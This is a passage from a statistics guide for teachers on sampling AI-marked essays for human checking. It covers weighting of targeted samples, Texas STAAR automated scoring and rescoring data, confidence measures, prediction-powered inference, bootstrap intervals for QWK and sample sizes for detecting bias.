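An adjustment worked out from 30 marked essays suits the other 120 only if the 30 resemble them. Estimating how good the machine's marks are also requires a sample that resembles the whole set. But a teacher who wants to correct as many wrong marks as possible has reason to mark unusual essays instead, because the machine is most likely to have failed on those.

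### Five ways to choose

| Choice | What the teacher marks | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 30 essays drawn by lot from all 150 | Estimating |
| Spread across the rank order | Every fifth essay in the machine's order | Estimating, with weak and strong essays sure to be included |
| Near a boundary | Essays that fall close to a cut-point between marks | Correcting marks that decide a grade |
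| Low confidence | Essays on which the model is least sure of its mark | Correcting |
| Model disagreement | Essays that two models marked differently | Correcting |

To draw a random sample, a teacher can give every essay a random number in a spreadsheet, sort by it and take the first 30. Taking the top 30 essays from the pile instead could skew the sample, because students who hand work in early may write differently from those who hand it in late.

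A simple random sample of 30 would usually contain between three and nine of the 30 essays the machine ranked highest. Taking every fifth essay in the machine's ranking, starting at random from one of the first five, guarantees exactly six. Every essay still has a one-in-five chance of selection, so the teacher can interpret the results much like those of a simple random sample.

Marking only the extremes, by contrast, makes the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a teacher marks the 15 essays at the top of the AI's ranking and the 15 at the bottom. If both sets of marks follow bell curves, a model whose correlation with the teacher is 0.53 over the whole set would show a correlation of about 0.75 in this sample. The correlation rises because very weak and very strong essays are easy to tell apart, and the sample leaves out the middling ones, which are harder to separate.

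Essays near a boundary are worth checking when one mark decides something, such as a pass. Identifying them requires finer scores than whole marks, such as those on a scale built from comparisons between essays. Checking these essays mostly finds errors of one mark, and would miss an excellent essay that the machine has placed in the middle of the 4s.

Choosing essays on which two models disagree has a similar weakness. Models tend to share mistakes, so two of them may both give a 4 to an essay that deserves a 6, and the essay won't be flagged. A teacher worried about score compression should therefore also read some essays from the top of the ranking, whether or not the models agree about them.

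### Reading a targeted sample correctly

Suppose the teacher flags 20 of the 150 essays, checks all of them, and finds eight with wrong marks, meaning marks outside the teacher's tolerance. The teacher also checks 13 of the other 130, chosen at random, and finds one wrong mark.

| Group | Essays | Checked | Wrong marks found | Estimated wrong marks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
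| Not flagged | 130 | 13 | 1 | 10 |
| All | 150 | 33 | 9 | 18 |

Nine wrong marks in 33 is 27%, but this is not the machine's error rate. Flagged essays make up 61% of the checked essays and only 13% of the set. To correct for this, the teacher works out the error rate in each group and multiplies it by the size of the group:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{g} N_g \times \frac{w_g}{n_g} = \frac{1}{150}\left(20\times\frac{8}{20} + 130\times\frac{1}{13}\right) = \frac{18}{150} = 12\%$$

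Here N is the number of essays in the set, N<sub>g</sub> is the number in group g, n<sub>g</sub> is the number checked in that group, and w<sub>g</sub> is the number of checked essays with wrong marks. Each flagged essay represents only itself, while each of the 13 other checked essays represents ten. The same weights apply to bias and to the averages inside QWK.

A teacher who rejected the machine because of the 27% would be reacting mostly to the choice of essays. The 12% is also rough, because it depends heavily on one essay. The estimate would have been 5% if none of the 13 had been wrong, and 19% if two had been. Checking no unflagged essays would be worse, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody checked.

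The flags did help the teacher find wrong marks. The teacher fixed nine, whereas 33 essays chosen at random from the whole set would have contained about four. By the same estimate, about nine wrong marks remain among the 117 unread essays. The final list therefore has an error rate of about 6%, half the machine's.

### How Texas divides the work

The state tests in Texas, known as STAAR, use both kinds of sample on a very large scale. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has given the first score to nearly all written answers in English. The engine is a program fitted to human scores, not a chatbot, but the problem of choosing what people should read is the same. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state chose answers in its reading and writing tests:

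1. The engine scores every response. Blank, very short or mostly copied ones get an automatic zero, and no person reads them.
2. About 10% of the rest go to human scorers at random.
3. Responses with unusual features also go to people. These include unfamiliar vocabulary, and essays on which the engine's two component models gave scores more than one point apart.
4. So do responses on which the engine's confidence is in the lowest tenth.

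The human scorers do not see the engine's score, so it cannot influence theirs, and the human score is final. In spring 2024 the system handled 9,690,388 responses, and people scored 28.2% of them.

| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 634,980 (9.8%) | 291,526 (9.0%) |
| Unusual features | 103,508 (1.6%) | 118,963 (3.7%) |
| Low confidence | 1,056,934 (16.3%) | 531,613 (16.5%) |
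| All human-scored | 1,795,422 (27.8%) | 942,102 (29.2%) |
| All responses | 6,467,813 | 3,222,575 |

The low-confidence group is larger than a tenth because the state's contractor refitted the engine during the testing season, and any response that either version flagged went to a person.

The next table compares the random and low-confidence groups, using averages across questions. For essays, the averages compare single scorers' marks for ideas (0 to 3) and for conventions such as grammar and spelling (0 to 2) with those of the engine's component models.

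| Comparison | Exact agreement, random | Exact agreement, low confidence | QWK, random | QWK, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, two people | 85% | 79% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Short answers, engine and person | 87% | 73% | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Essays, two people | 67% | 55% | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Essays, engine and person | 69% | 54% | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Texas draws its random sample before considering confidence, so results from that group can be used without weights. Pooling the two groups of short answers would give an agreement rate of about 78%, nine points lower than in the random sample alone.

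On flagged short answers, the engine's agreement with people fell by about 15 points, while agreement between people fell by only six, so the flags had found a weakness in the engine. On flagged essays, both fell by similar amounts, which suggests the flags had mostly found essays that are hard for anyone to score. A single human mark on one of these essays is therefore not a reliable correction. The agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that low-confidence responses often lie on the border between two scores, which is also where two people are most likely to differ. A teacher may do better to ask a colleague for a second opinion on such an essay than to overrule the engine quickly.

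Having experts score some of the flagged responses was hardly worth the effort. About 65,000 responses went to them because of unfamiliar vocabulary, and nearly all received a zero. The agency is considering dropping this check. Human scoring was far more informative for essays flagged for unusual scores, which received marks across almost the whole range.

The random sample also has a gap, because it excluded essays that got an automatic zero. These made up about 10% of all essays and almost 16% of third-graders' essays. The random checks covered about a tenth of the rest, and the agreement figures leave out the automatic zeros, so they can't show whether those zeros were fair. A teacher should draw the random sample from every essay that receives a mark, including any the software rejects.

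The contractor had also used 29% of the random short answers and 17% of the random essays to refit and test the engine, so the agreement figures don't come from a fully independent test. The figures also aren't recent, although in July 2026 the Spring 2024 study was still the latest report on automated scoring listed on the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest* page.

### What rescoring requests show

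Texas school districts have meanwhile been choosing essays for people to rescore. A district can request rescoring of a response for $50, a fee the state waives if the score changes. Menchaca (2026) reported in the Texas Tribune article *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that human rescoring had raised thousands of reading results. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) repeats the Tribune's figures of 2,758 requests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, equal to about 21% of the requests.

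That percentage is not the engine's error rate, since schools choose responses that they think scored too low, and the fee discourages them from submitting doubtful ones. Even a random selection would produce many increases. In the spring 2024 random sample, the engine and the human scorers gave different totals for ideas or for conventions on 39% to 51% of essays, depending on the question. Their average scores were close, so the human scorers must have given the higher total on roughly 20% to 25% of essays. The 2026 requests also included short answers, on which disagreement is rarer, but an increase in 21% of cases is still not strong evidence that the engine is harsh.

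People score only about a quarter of responses, but they had given 42% of the scores that the state later raised. This doesn't show that people score worse than the engine, because the responses sent to people include the hardest ones, and a second reader is more likely to disagree about those.

Other results are harder to dismiss. According to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (Cave, 2025), published by a Texas teachers' association, Dallas submitted more than 5,400 responses for rescoring in 2025, and about 35% received higher scores. Among third-grade tests, 85% of those rescored in Dallas and 70% of those rescored across the state received higher scores. In the 2024 random sample, third-grade essays averaged 3.47 points out of 10 from human markers and 3.38 from the engine, a negligible difference. But that sample is from a different year and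 excludes automatic zeros, so it can't show whether the engine scored third-grade essays too low in 2025. Having people rescore a few hundred randomly chosen third-grade essays from 2025, including the zeros, could settle that. David DeMatthews, a professor of education policy, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescores were a cause for concern but not decisive evidence that automated scoring was lowering results.

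Texas has also begun rescoring some essays without a request. The Texas Education Agency (2026) announced that, starting with the December 2025 tests, people rescore a student's essay whenever the total test score is within one point of the next performance level. In September 2026, The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit from manual rescoring, and that some districts' ratings would rise as a result.

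But the automatic rule can lift students who just missed a level without ever checking those who reached it because an essay score was too generous. Results therefore tend to rise even if the original scores were right on average. A teacher who wants to be fair at a boundary should check essays just above it as well as just below, and should not judge the machine by the number of marks raised.

### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

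The Texas engine has a separate statistical model that predicts whether its score will match a person's. On short answers, the model flagged 16% of responses as low-confidence, and these contained roughly a third of the engine's disagreements with people. On essays, a flagged group of about the same size contained roughly a quarter. A random selection of that size would have contained about 16% of the disagreements, so the flags helped but missed most of them.

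A teacher using a chatbot has simpler options. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three: asking the model to state its confidence, running it five times and counting how often it gave the same verdict, and reading off the probability it assigned to the words "yes" and "no". Seven open-weight models decided whether students' science answers met a single requirement, which is an easier task than choosing one of six marks for an essay.

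Stated confidence came closest to actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.17, compared with 0.23 for repeated runs and 0.24 for word probabilities. For choosing what to check, though, the level of confidence matters less than whether it is lower when the model is wrong. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the best-calibrated stated confidence, averaged only 0.67. Among the larger models, word probabilities separated correct verdicts from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did on two of the three collections, despite being less well calibrated.

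An AUC of 0.67 would help modestly with the 150 essays. If 18 marks were wrong and the confidence scores followed bell curves, the 20 essays with the lowest confidence would include about five of the wrong marks. Twenty random essays would include two or three, and the essays flagged in the worked example included eight.

The models also rarely showed low confidence. Taken together, 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8, and the five repeated runs were unanimous 90% of the time. A rule such as "check anything below 50%" would flag almost nothing, so it is better to sort the essays by confidence and start with the lowest. Confidence is even less reliable for deciding which essays to leave unchecked. In the best case, Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues could accept only 19.5% of verdicts while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts to 5% or less. None of the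 seven models is among today's leading ones, which may do better.

### Sets of plausible marks

*Beyond the Score* (Karim, Wang and Yuan, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single mark with a set of plausible ones. The method requires a calibration sample of human-marked essays and a model that gives a probability for every possible mark. For each essay in the sample, the program looks up the probability the model gave to the human mark. It then finds a threshold that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new essay, it keeps every mark whose probability reaches the threshold.

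Suppose the threshold is 15%. If the model gives an essay a 70% chance of a 3, 20% of a 4 and 10% of a 2, the set contains 3 and 4. If it gives another essay a 92% chance of a 3, the set contains only 3. The teacher would check the first essay before the second.

The method guarantees that, on average, the sets contain the human mark for at least 90% of new essays, however good or bad the model is. A poor model meets the target with larger sets:

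| Essays and possible marks | Model | Sets containing the human mark | Average marks per set | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American school essays, 11 marks | Llama-3 8B | 91% | 2.81 | 0.80 |
| American school essays, 11 marks | Qwen-2.5 3B | 91% | 3.51 | 0.69 |
| TOEFL English test, 3 bands | Llama-3 8B | 89% | 1.29 | 0.70 |
| Cambridge English exam, 3 bands | Llama-3 8B | 88% | 1.74 | 0.28 |
| Cambridge English exam, 3 bands | Qwen-2.5 3B | 95% | 2.30 | 0.16 |

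In the last row, the sets contained the right band 95% of the time because they usually included at least two of the three bands. Such sets give a teacher little help in choosing which essays to mark. Karim and colleagues suggest sending essays with larger sets to a person, but they had not yet tried this with teachers.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration essays and the new ones are interchangeable, as they are when the teacher draws the calibration sample at random from the same batch. Calibrating on flagged essays would break the guarantee, and calibrating on last year's essays on another topic might too. The guarantee is also an average over all essays, so the prediction sets could contain the right mark for nearly every middling essay but miss it for many of the best. Thirty random essays are enough to set a threshold, the third-lowest of the 30 probabilities. But Karim and colleagues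 first trained their models on more than 1,200 marked essays in each collection. Many chatbots also do not show probabilities.

### Checking where a correction would matter

An uncertain mark is not always worth checking, since correcting it may not change anything important. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (Singla, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on a spoken English exam in which six answers determined each candidate's overall grade. It compared three ways of choosing answers for people to rescore. Random sampling gave every answer the same chance. Uncertainty sampling favoured answers with scores that the machine often got wrong. Reward sampling also took into account how much a corrected score would change the candidate's overall grade.

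For one scoring program, the share of candidates with the correct overall grade rose as follows.

| Answers rescored by people | Random | Uncertainty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 10% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 80% | 88% |

Uncertainty sampling barely beat random sampling on this program and the three other real ones. It chose answers only by how often their machine score was wrong, so it treated all answers with the same score alike. The gain from reward sampling depended on having six answers per candidate. With one essay per student, the nearest equivalent is to check the marks that would change a student's term grade or whether they pass.

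Singla and colleagues estimated the system's accuracy from a separate sample of 200, because they had chosen the rescored answers to find mistakes. The separate sample favoured candidates for whom the machine's scores were more certain, so it too would need weights to be representative.

A teacher with time for only 30 essays would do best to choose them all at random. All 30 are needed to work out or test an adjustment, and replacing ten of them with flagged essays would correct only a few extra marks. With a few more hours, the teacher can check flagged essays from the other 120 and keep those results separate from the random sample. If wrong marks are no more common among the flagged essays than in the random sample, the flags aren't working, and the remaining time is better spent on more random essays or on those near a boundary.

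## How large the sampling error is

With a different random sample of 30 essays, the teacher would get a slightly different bias and a different QWK, and might judge the machine differently. This sampling error remains even if every human mark is right. A sample of 30 measures the machine's average error fairly well, its QWK only roughly, and its rare large mistakes hardly at all.

### The average gap

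Suppose the teacher's marks for the 30 essays are 0.4 higher than the machine's on average, so the machine's bias is −0.4, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8. These figures are close to those in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, where Llama 3.1 70B with a short prompt marked American school essays 0.39 below the human marks on average. The published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the gaps.

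The standard error is the typical distance between the average gap in a sample and the average gap over the whole set:

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{n}{N}} = \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{30}}\times\sqrt{1-\frac{30}{150}} = 0.146\times 0.894 = 0.13$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the gaps, n is the number of essays in the sample and N is the number in the set. Multiplying the standard error by 2.05 gives a 95% interval of 0.4 ± 0.27, or 0.13 to 0.67. The multiplier is slightly above the usual 1.96 because the teacher estimates the standard deviation from only 30 essays. If the teacher drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average gap for all 150 essays.

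The second square root is the small-population correction. It accounts for the sample already including a fifth of the essays, and it reaches zero when the teacher marks all of them. Here it narrows the interval from ±0.30 to ±0.27. For 30 essays out of 1,500, the interval would be ±0.30. The number of essays in the sample therefore matters much more than their share of the set, and an exam board loses little precision by taking only slightly larger samples from larger schools. If the teacher keeps the human marks for the 30 and corrects only the other 120, the average gap for those 120 is less certain, at ±0.33.

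These formulas assume that the sample is random or otherwise representative of the whole set. Picking an equal number of essays at each machine mark can produce an apparent bias where none exists. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example where the only marks are 1 and 2. The second marker gives half the essays a 1 and half a 2, whatever the first marker gave them. If the first marker also gave 50 of the 100 rescored essays a 1 and 50 a 2, the two averages match. If the first marker gave 90 of them a 2, the second marker looks 0.4 of a mark harsher. If the first marker gave 80 of them a 1, the second marker looks 0.3 of a mark more generous. A teacher who has chosen essays this way can correct for it by treating each machine mark as a group and applying the group weights used earlier for flagged essays.

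### Correct on average, wrong on single essays

Adding 0.4 to every machine mark corrects the estimated average gap, but the gaps still have a standard deviation of 0.8. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of the corrected marks will be within about a mark and a half of the teacher's. Roughly 32 of the 150 will still be more than one mark out, including about nine that are more than a mark and a half out. The typical error (root mean square) falls only from 0.89 of a mark to about 0.81.

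If the teacher reports whole marks, adding 0.4 changes nothing, because a 3 becomes 3.4 and rounds back to 3. A correction above 0.5 would raise every essay by a full mark. The interval of 0.13 to 0.67 includes corrections on both sides of 0.5, so the sample doesn't settle whether leaving the marks alone or adding a full mark would be more accurate. On the best estimate, leaving them alone is better, because adding a full mark would turn marks that are 0.4 too low on average into marks that are 0.6 too high. A correction of 0.4 is useful only if the teacher reports decimals, or if the machine produces finer scores that the teacher can convert to whole marks with cut-points.

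### Estimating the class average

The sample is better suited to estimating the average mark the teacher would have given the whole set, which a department might use to compare one year with another. The teacher could average the 30 human marks, but that ignores the machine's marks for the other 120 essays. Averaging the machine's 150 marks uses every essay but includes the machine's bias.

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, combines the two:

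$$\text{estimated average} = \text{machine's average over all 150} + \text{average (human} - \text{machine) gap in the 30}$$

Suppose the machine's average mark is 2.7 over the whole set and 2.6 over the 30 sampled essays, and the teacher's average for those 30 is 3.0. The teacher marked the sample 0.4 higher than the machine did, so the estimate for the whole set is 2.7 + 0.4, or 3.1. This is higher than the teacher's 3.0 because the sampled essays seem slightly weaker than the full set, judging by the machine's marks.

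Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is identical to a formula survey statisticians have used since the 1970s. The machine has marked all 150 essays, so its average has no sampling error. All the uncertainty comes from the average gap between the human and machine marks, and the interval is again ±0.27. If the human marks have a standard deviation of 1.0, the same calculation without the machine gives ±0.33. Narrowing that to ±0.27 would take about 42 human-marked essays, so the machine's marks save the teacher from marking 12 more essays, which would take four hours at 20 minutes each.

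The method also works for a pass rate. If the machine passes 100 of the 150 essays, its pass rate is 67%. In the sample of 30, suppose the teacher passes three essays that the machine failed and fails one that it passed. That adds a net two passes in 30, or 7 percentage points, so the estimated pass rate is 73%, give or take 12 points, compared with 15 points from the human marks alone. An older correction, common in medicine, estimates how often the machine wrongly passes essays and how often it wrongly fails them, then adjusts the pass rate for both. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples.

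### When the machine's marks don't help

The estimate improves on human marks alone only if the gaps vary less than the human marks do. Their standard deviation depends on the spread of each set of marks and on the correlation r between them:

$$s_{\text{gap}}^2 = s_h^2 + s_m^2 - 2\,r\,s_h\,s_m$$

The gain disappears when r falls to s<sub>m</sub>/(2s<sub>h</sub>), which is 0.5 if the machine's marks are as spread out as the teacher's. The physics essays described earlier had a rank correlation of about 0.1 and a nearly human spread of machine marks, so their correlation would be far below this threshold. If the human marks had a standard deviation of 1.0, using such a machine would widen the interval from ±0.33 to about ±0.45.

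A tuned version of the method avoids much of this harm by giving less weight to a poor machine. It multiplies the machine's contribution by the slope of the least squares line from the section on adjusting marks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that this version reduces the number of human marks needed by a fraction of about r<sup>2</sup>, where r is the correlation between machine and human marks. A correlation of 0.53, typical of the open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study, would save about 28% of the human marking, and a correlation of 0.9 would save about 81%. The rule assumes that the full set is much larger than the sample.

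Tuning adds some error in small samples, because the teacher must estimate the slope from the same few essays. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when this error outweighs the benefit. If marks follow a bell curve and the full set of essays is very large, the tuned version beats human marks alone only when the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of essays marked by hand. With 30 marked essays the threshold is 0.19, which most models pass easily. With a correlation of 0.1, tuning would begin to help only after about 100 marked essays. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same essays to choose the slope and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. Splitting the sample to avoid this raises the threshold for 30 essays to 0.28.

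Marking more essays can't fix the error from correcting different groups by the same amount. Suppose the machine marks one class 0.6 too low and another 0.2 too low, and the teacher adds the average gap of 0.4 to both. The difference between the class averages is still wrong by 0.4, even with 1,000 marked essays. Mozer recommends correcting each group separately. This removes the bias, but with two classes of 75 students and 15 essays marked from each class, the interval for the difference between the classes is about ±0.5.

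*Automated L2 Proficiency Scoring* (Arronte Alvarez and Fincham, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to language scores. The researchers used 1,721 practice conversations between learners of English and an AI agent. People scored 590 of these for vocabulary and grammar, and the researchers trained small scoring programs on 445 of the 590. They then added machine-scored conversations to the training data, 100 at a time, as long as accuracy improved and the interval around the estimated accuracy stayed narrow enough.

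Using the scoring program's own scores allowed 700 extra conversations to be added, and accuracy rose by up to 23%. GPT-4o's scores allowed 200 to be added, and GPT-4o-mini's only 100. Treating the language models' scores as human scores overstated the certainty of the results. Intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so 77% of the time for GPT-4o and 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

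The paper's 157% gain in sample size comes from adding 700 machine-scored conversations to the training data. It doesn't mean the human scores became two and a half times as informative. By the rule of thumb above, that would require a correlation of about 0.78 between machine and human scores.

### The bootstrap and QWK

QWK has no equally simple formula for its standard error, because it is a ratio of two averages that both depend on the sample. Researchers usually rely on the bootstrap, which uses the sample itself to imitate the drawing of new samples:

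1. A program draws 30 essays at random from the 30 marked ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some essays appear several times, and about a third do not appear at all.
2. It computes QWK for this new set.
3. It repeats both steps, typically 2,000 times.
4. It sorts the 2,000 values and discards the lowest 50 and the highest 50. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

The bootstrap must draw each essay's human and machine marks together. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a version that draws single annotations instead of whole texts. With only two marks per essay, that version would often draw one mark without the other.

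Rangel and Davalos used the bootstrap for all 22 of their models. On the first 50 essays, the median interval extended 0.18 on either side of the measured QWK. They also ran the open-weight models on all 1,000 essays, so readers can check how far off the early results were.

| Model | QWK on 50 essays (95% interval) | QWK on 1,000 essays (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 (0.42 to 0.76) | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.55) |
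| GLM-5.2 | 0.59 (0.38 to 0.75) | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.64) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.58 (0.54 to 0.61) |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.38 (0.13 to 0.55) | 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54) |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.12 (−0.09 to 0.31) | 0.28 (0.23 to 0.33) |

On 50 essays, MiniMax-M2.7 was the best open-weight model and led GLM-5.3 by 0.23 in QWK, but on 1,000 essays the two were level. For all 18 open-weight models, the intervals from the first 50 essays were wide enough to include the QWK on 1,000 essays, which differed from the 50-essay estimate by up to 0.16.

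The width of an interval is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Scaling from 50 essays to 30 gives about ±0.23, and the small-population correction reduces this to ±0.21 for a set of 150. The ordinary bootstrap leaves out that correction, so its interval would be slightly too wide. Drawing more than 2,000 bootstrap samples makes the ends of the interval steadier but does not narrow it.

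The intervals are also lopsided when QWK is high. For Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 0.75 on the 50 essays, the interval extended 0.16 below that figure but only 0.10 above, because QWK cannot exceed 1. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of 890 QWK values for machine scoring of children's short answers, handles this by converting each value to a scale without such a limit:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+\text{QWK}}{1-\text{QWK}}$$

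On this scale, Fable's interval extends almost equally in both directions, by 0.29 and 0.30. If a sample of 30 essays has a QWK of 0.70, the same conversion gives an interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for the whole set. A sample of 30 is therefore far too small to check whether a machine meets the 0.70 threshold, unless its QWK is well above or below 0.70.

Comparing two prompts or two models on the same essays is more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusually hard essay affects both. The program should compute both QWKs for every new sample and build an interval for the difference. Rangel and Davalos did this for the 1,000 essays and found that GLM-5.2 was not significantly better than Gemma 4 31B. The interval for its advantage was −0.007 to 0.061, which just includes zero.

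The bootstrap can only reuse essays that the teacher has marked. If the sample contains no essay that deserves a 6, none of the 2,000 new samples will contain one, and the interval will not reflect the machine's errors on such essays.

### How many essays reveal a bias

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska used the bootstrap to find how many essays it takes to detect a bias. They started with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% interval for the bias excluded zero. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B, with a short prompt and with the full rubric. Each case has two sample sizes because each collection has two parts.

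| What the model marked | Bias, short prompt | Essays needed | Bias, full rubric | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **American school essays** | | | | |
| Whole essay | −0.39 | 20 and 20 | −0.05 | 515 and 1,460 |
| **Learners of English (ELLIPSE)** | | | | |
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | −0.55 | 10 and 5 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 10 and 10 | −0.73 | 5 and 5 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 5 and 10 | −0.67 | 5 and 5 |
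| Phraseology | −0.74 | 5 and 5 | −1.07 | 5 and 5 |
| Grammar | −1.04 | 5 and 5 | −0.95 | 5 and 5 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 5 and 5 | −1.03 | 5 and 5 |
| **Learners of English (DREsS)** | | | | |
| Language | −0.50 | 20 and 10 | −0.62 | 10 and 5 |
| Organization | −0.24 | 525 and 25 | −0.40 | 155 and 15 |
| Content | +0.18 | 95 and 100 | +0.02 | 340 and not reached |

The numbers differ so much mainly because the biases do. In a large set, the interval just excludes zero when the sample size is about (2s/bias)<sup>2</sup>. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8, the sample size is 16 essays for a bias of 0.4, 64 for a bias of 0.2 and about 1,000 for a bias of 0.05. A bias that takes 1,000 essays to detect is usually too small for a teacher to worry about.

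These minimum sizes are too small for planning. A sample that just meets the formula's minimum detects the bias about half the time, because half of all samples show a smaller gap than the true one. An 80% chance of detection requires about twice as many essays, or 31 for a bias of 0.4.

The researchers' procedure also tests for bias repeatedly, which gives it many opportunities to find one by chance. If all five gaps in the first sample have the same sign, the bootstrap interval must exclude zero, and with an unbiased machine this would happen about once in 16 tries. If the interval includes zero, the procedure tries again with ten essays, then 15, and so on. The large biases in grammar and conventions are real, because they appear across thousands of essays, but a teacher who stopped at the first convincing result could easily be misled about a smaller bias. The two figures for organization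 with the short prompt, 525 and 25, show that one batch may reveal little about the next.

Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than measuring it precisely. Five essays would be enough to establish that Llama marked grammar too harshly, but the published figures imply an interval of about ±0.8 around the bias of −1.04, so the right correction could be anything from a quarter of a mark to almost two marks.

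### Rare gross errors

An average can look fine even when a few essays are badly misplaced. Suppose the machine's mark differs from the teacher's by at least two marks on six of the 150 essays. That is 4% of the set, slightly below the 5% to 18% range for open-weight models in Rangel and Davalos's study.

The chance that a random sample of 30 contains none of the six comes from counting the possible samples. The first of the six is among the 120 unmarked essays with probability 120/150. If it is, the second is among the remaining 119 unmarked places out of 149, and so on:

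$$P(\text{miss all six}) = \frac{120}{150}\times\frac{119}{149}\times\frac{118}{148}\times\frac{117}{147}\times\frac{116}{146}\times\frac{115}{145} \approx 26\%$$

With a sample of 15, the chance of missing all six wrongly marked essays is about 53%. The teacher would need to mark 58 essays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A sample of 30 contains 1.2 of the six on average, leaving almost five wrong marks among the unread essays.

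Veterinary scientists use the same calculation to decide how many animals to test for a disease. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* extends it to imperfect tests, which miss some infected animals. A teacher can also miss errors, and if the teacher recognises only 80% of the gross errors in the sample, the chance of finding none rises from 26% to 35%.

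If the teacher finds no gross errors, the "rule of three" gives an upper limit on how common they might be. If a fraction p of essays have gross errors, the chance of finding none in n essays from a very large set is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding none in 30 essays is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 10%, or 15 essays in a set of 150.

This is too pessimistic for a small set, because the teacher has already read a fifth of the essays. The exact limit is the largest number of gross errors that a sample of 30 would miss entirely at least 5% of the time. With 12 in the set, the chance of missing them all is 6.1%, and with 13 it is 4.8%, so the limit is 12. Multiplying 3/n by the share of essays left unread gives a quick approximation, here 10% × 0.8 = 8%, which is also 12 essays. If the teacher finds one gross error in the 30, there could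 be as many as 20 in the set.

Only a complete check could rule out gross errors. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about disease, where certainty would require a perfect test of every individual. But gross errors are more common in some kinds of essay, so a targeted sample can find more of them. In Rangel and Davalos's study, at least two thirds of the models were two or more marks out on the same 36 essays. As usual, the essays marked too low were longer, with a median of 674 words for those 24 compared with 236 for the 12 marked too high.

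### Small groups

The same sample is much less informative about a small group within the class. If 12 of the 150 pupils are multilingual, a random sample of 30 will contain two or three of their essays on average, and has a 26% chance of containing one or none. If it contains two, and their gaps vary as much as those in the rest of the class, the interval for the group's average gap is about ±1.0. The machine could mark these pupils half a mark too low and the sample would not reliably show it. A correction based on all 30 essays would mostly reflect the other pupils.

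The teacher can instead mark all 12 essays. That means marking about ten more than the sample already includes, which takes a little over three hours. The average gap for these 12 pupils then has no sampling error. But the 12 are still a small sample for estimating the gap among other multilingual pupils. The interval for that estimate is about ±0.5, so an average gap of half a mark would be on the edge of what chance alone could produce.

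### What each sample size can detect

The right sample size depends on what the teacher wants to know. In *Sample-Size Requirements for Automated Essay Scoring*, Haberman and Sinharay (2008) found that several hundred human-marked essays were enough to build a traditional scoring program for a single question, and that fewer than 100 per question could be enough when one program served a family of similar questions. Checking a language model's average level takes far fewer essays, because the teacher estimates one number instead of fitting a program.

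The table applies this section's calculations to a random sample from the set of 150. It assumes gaps with a standard deviation of 0.8 and 20 minutes of marking per essay. The QWK column is a rough scaling of Rangel and Davalos's median interval. The column for possible gross errors gives the most that could be in the set, with 95% confidence, if the sample contains none. A teacher who uses 15 essays to estimate an adjustment and another 15 to test it gets only the first row's precision for each task.

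| Essays marked | Hours | Average gap, in marks | QWK | Chance of missing all six gross errors | Gross errors possible if none found | Essays expected from a group of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | ±0.42 | ±0.31 | 53% | 25 | 1.2 |
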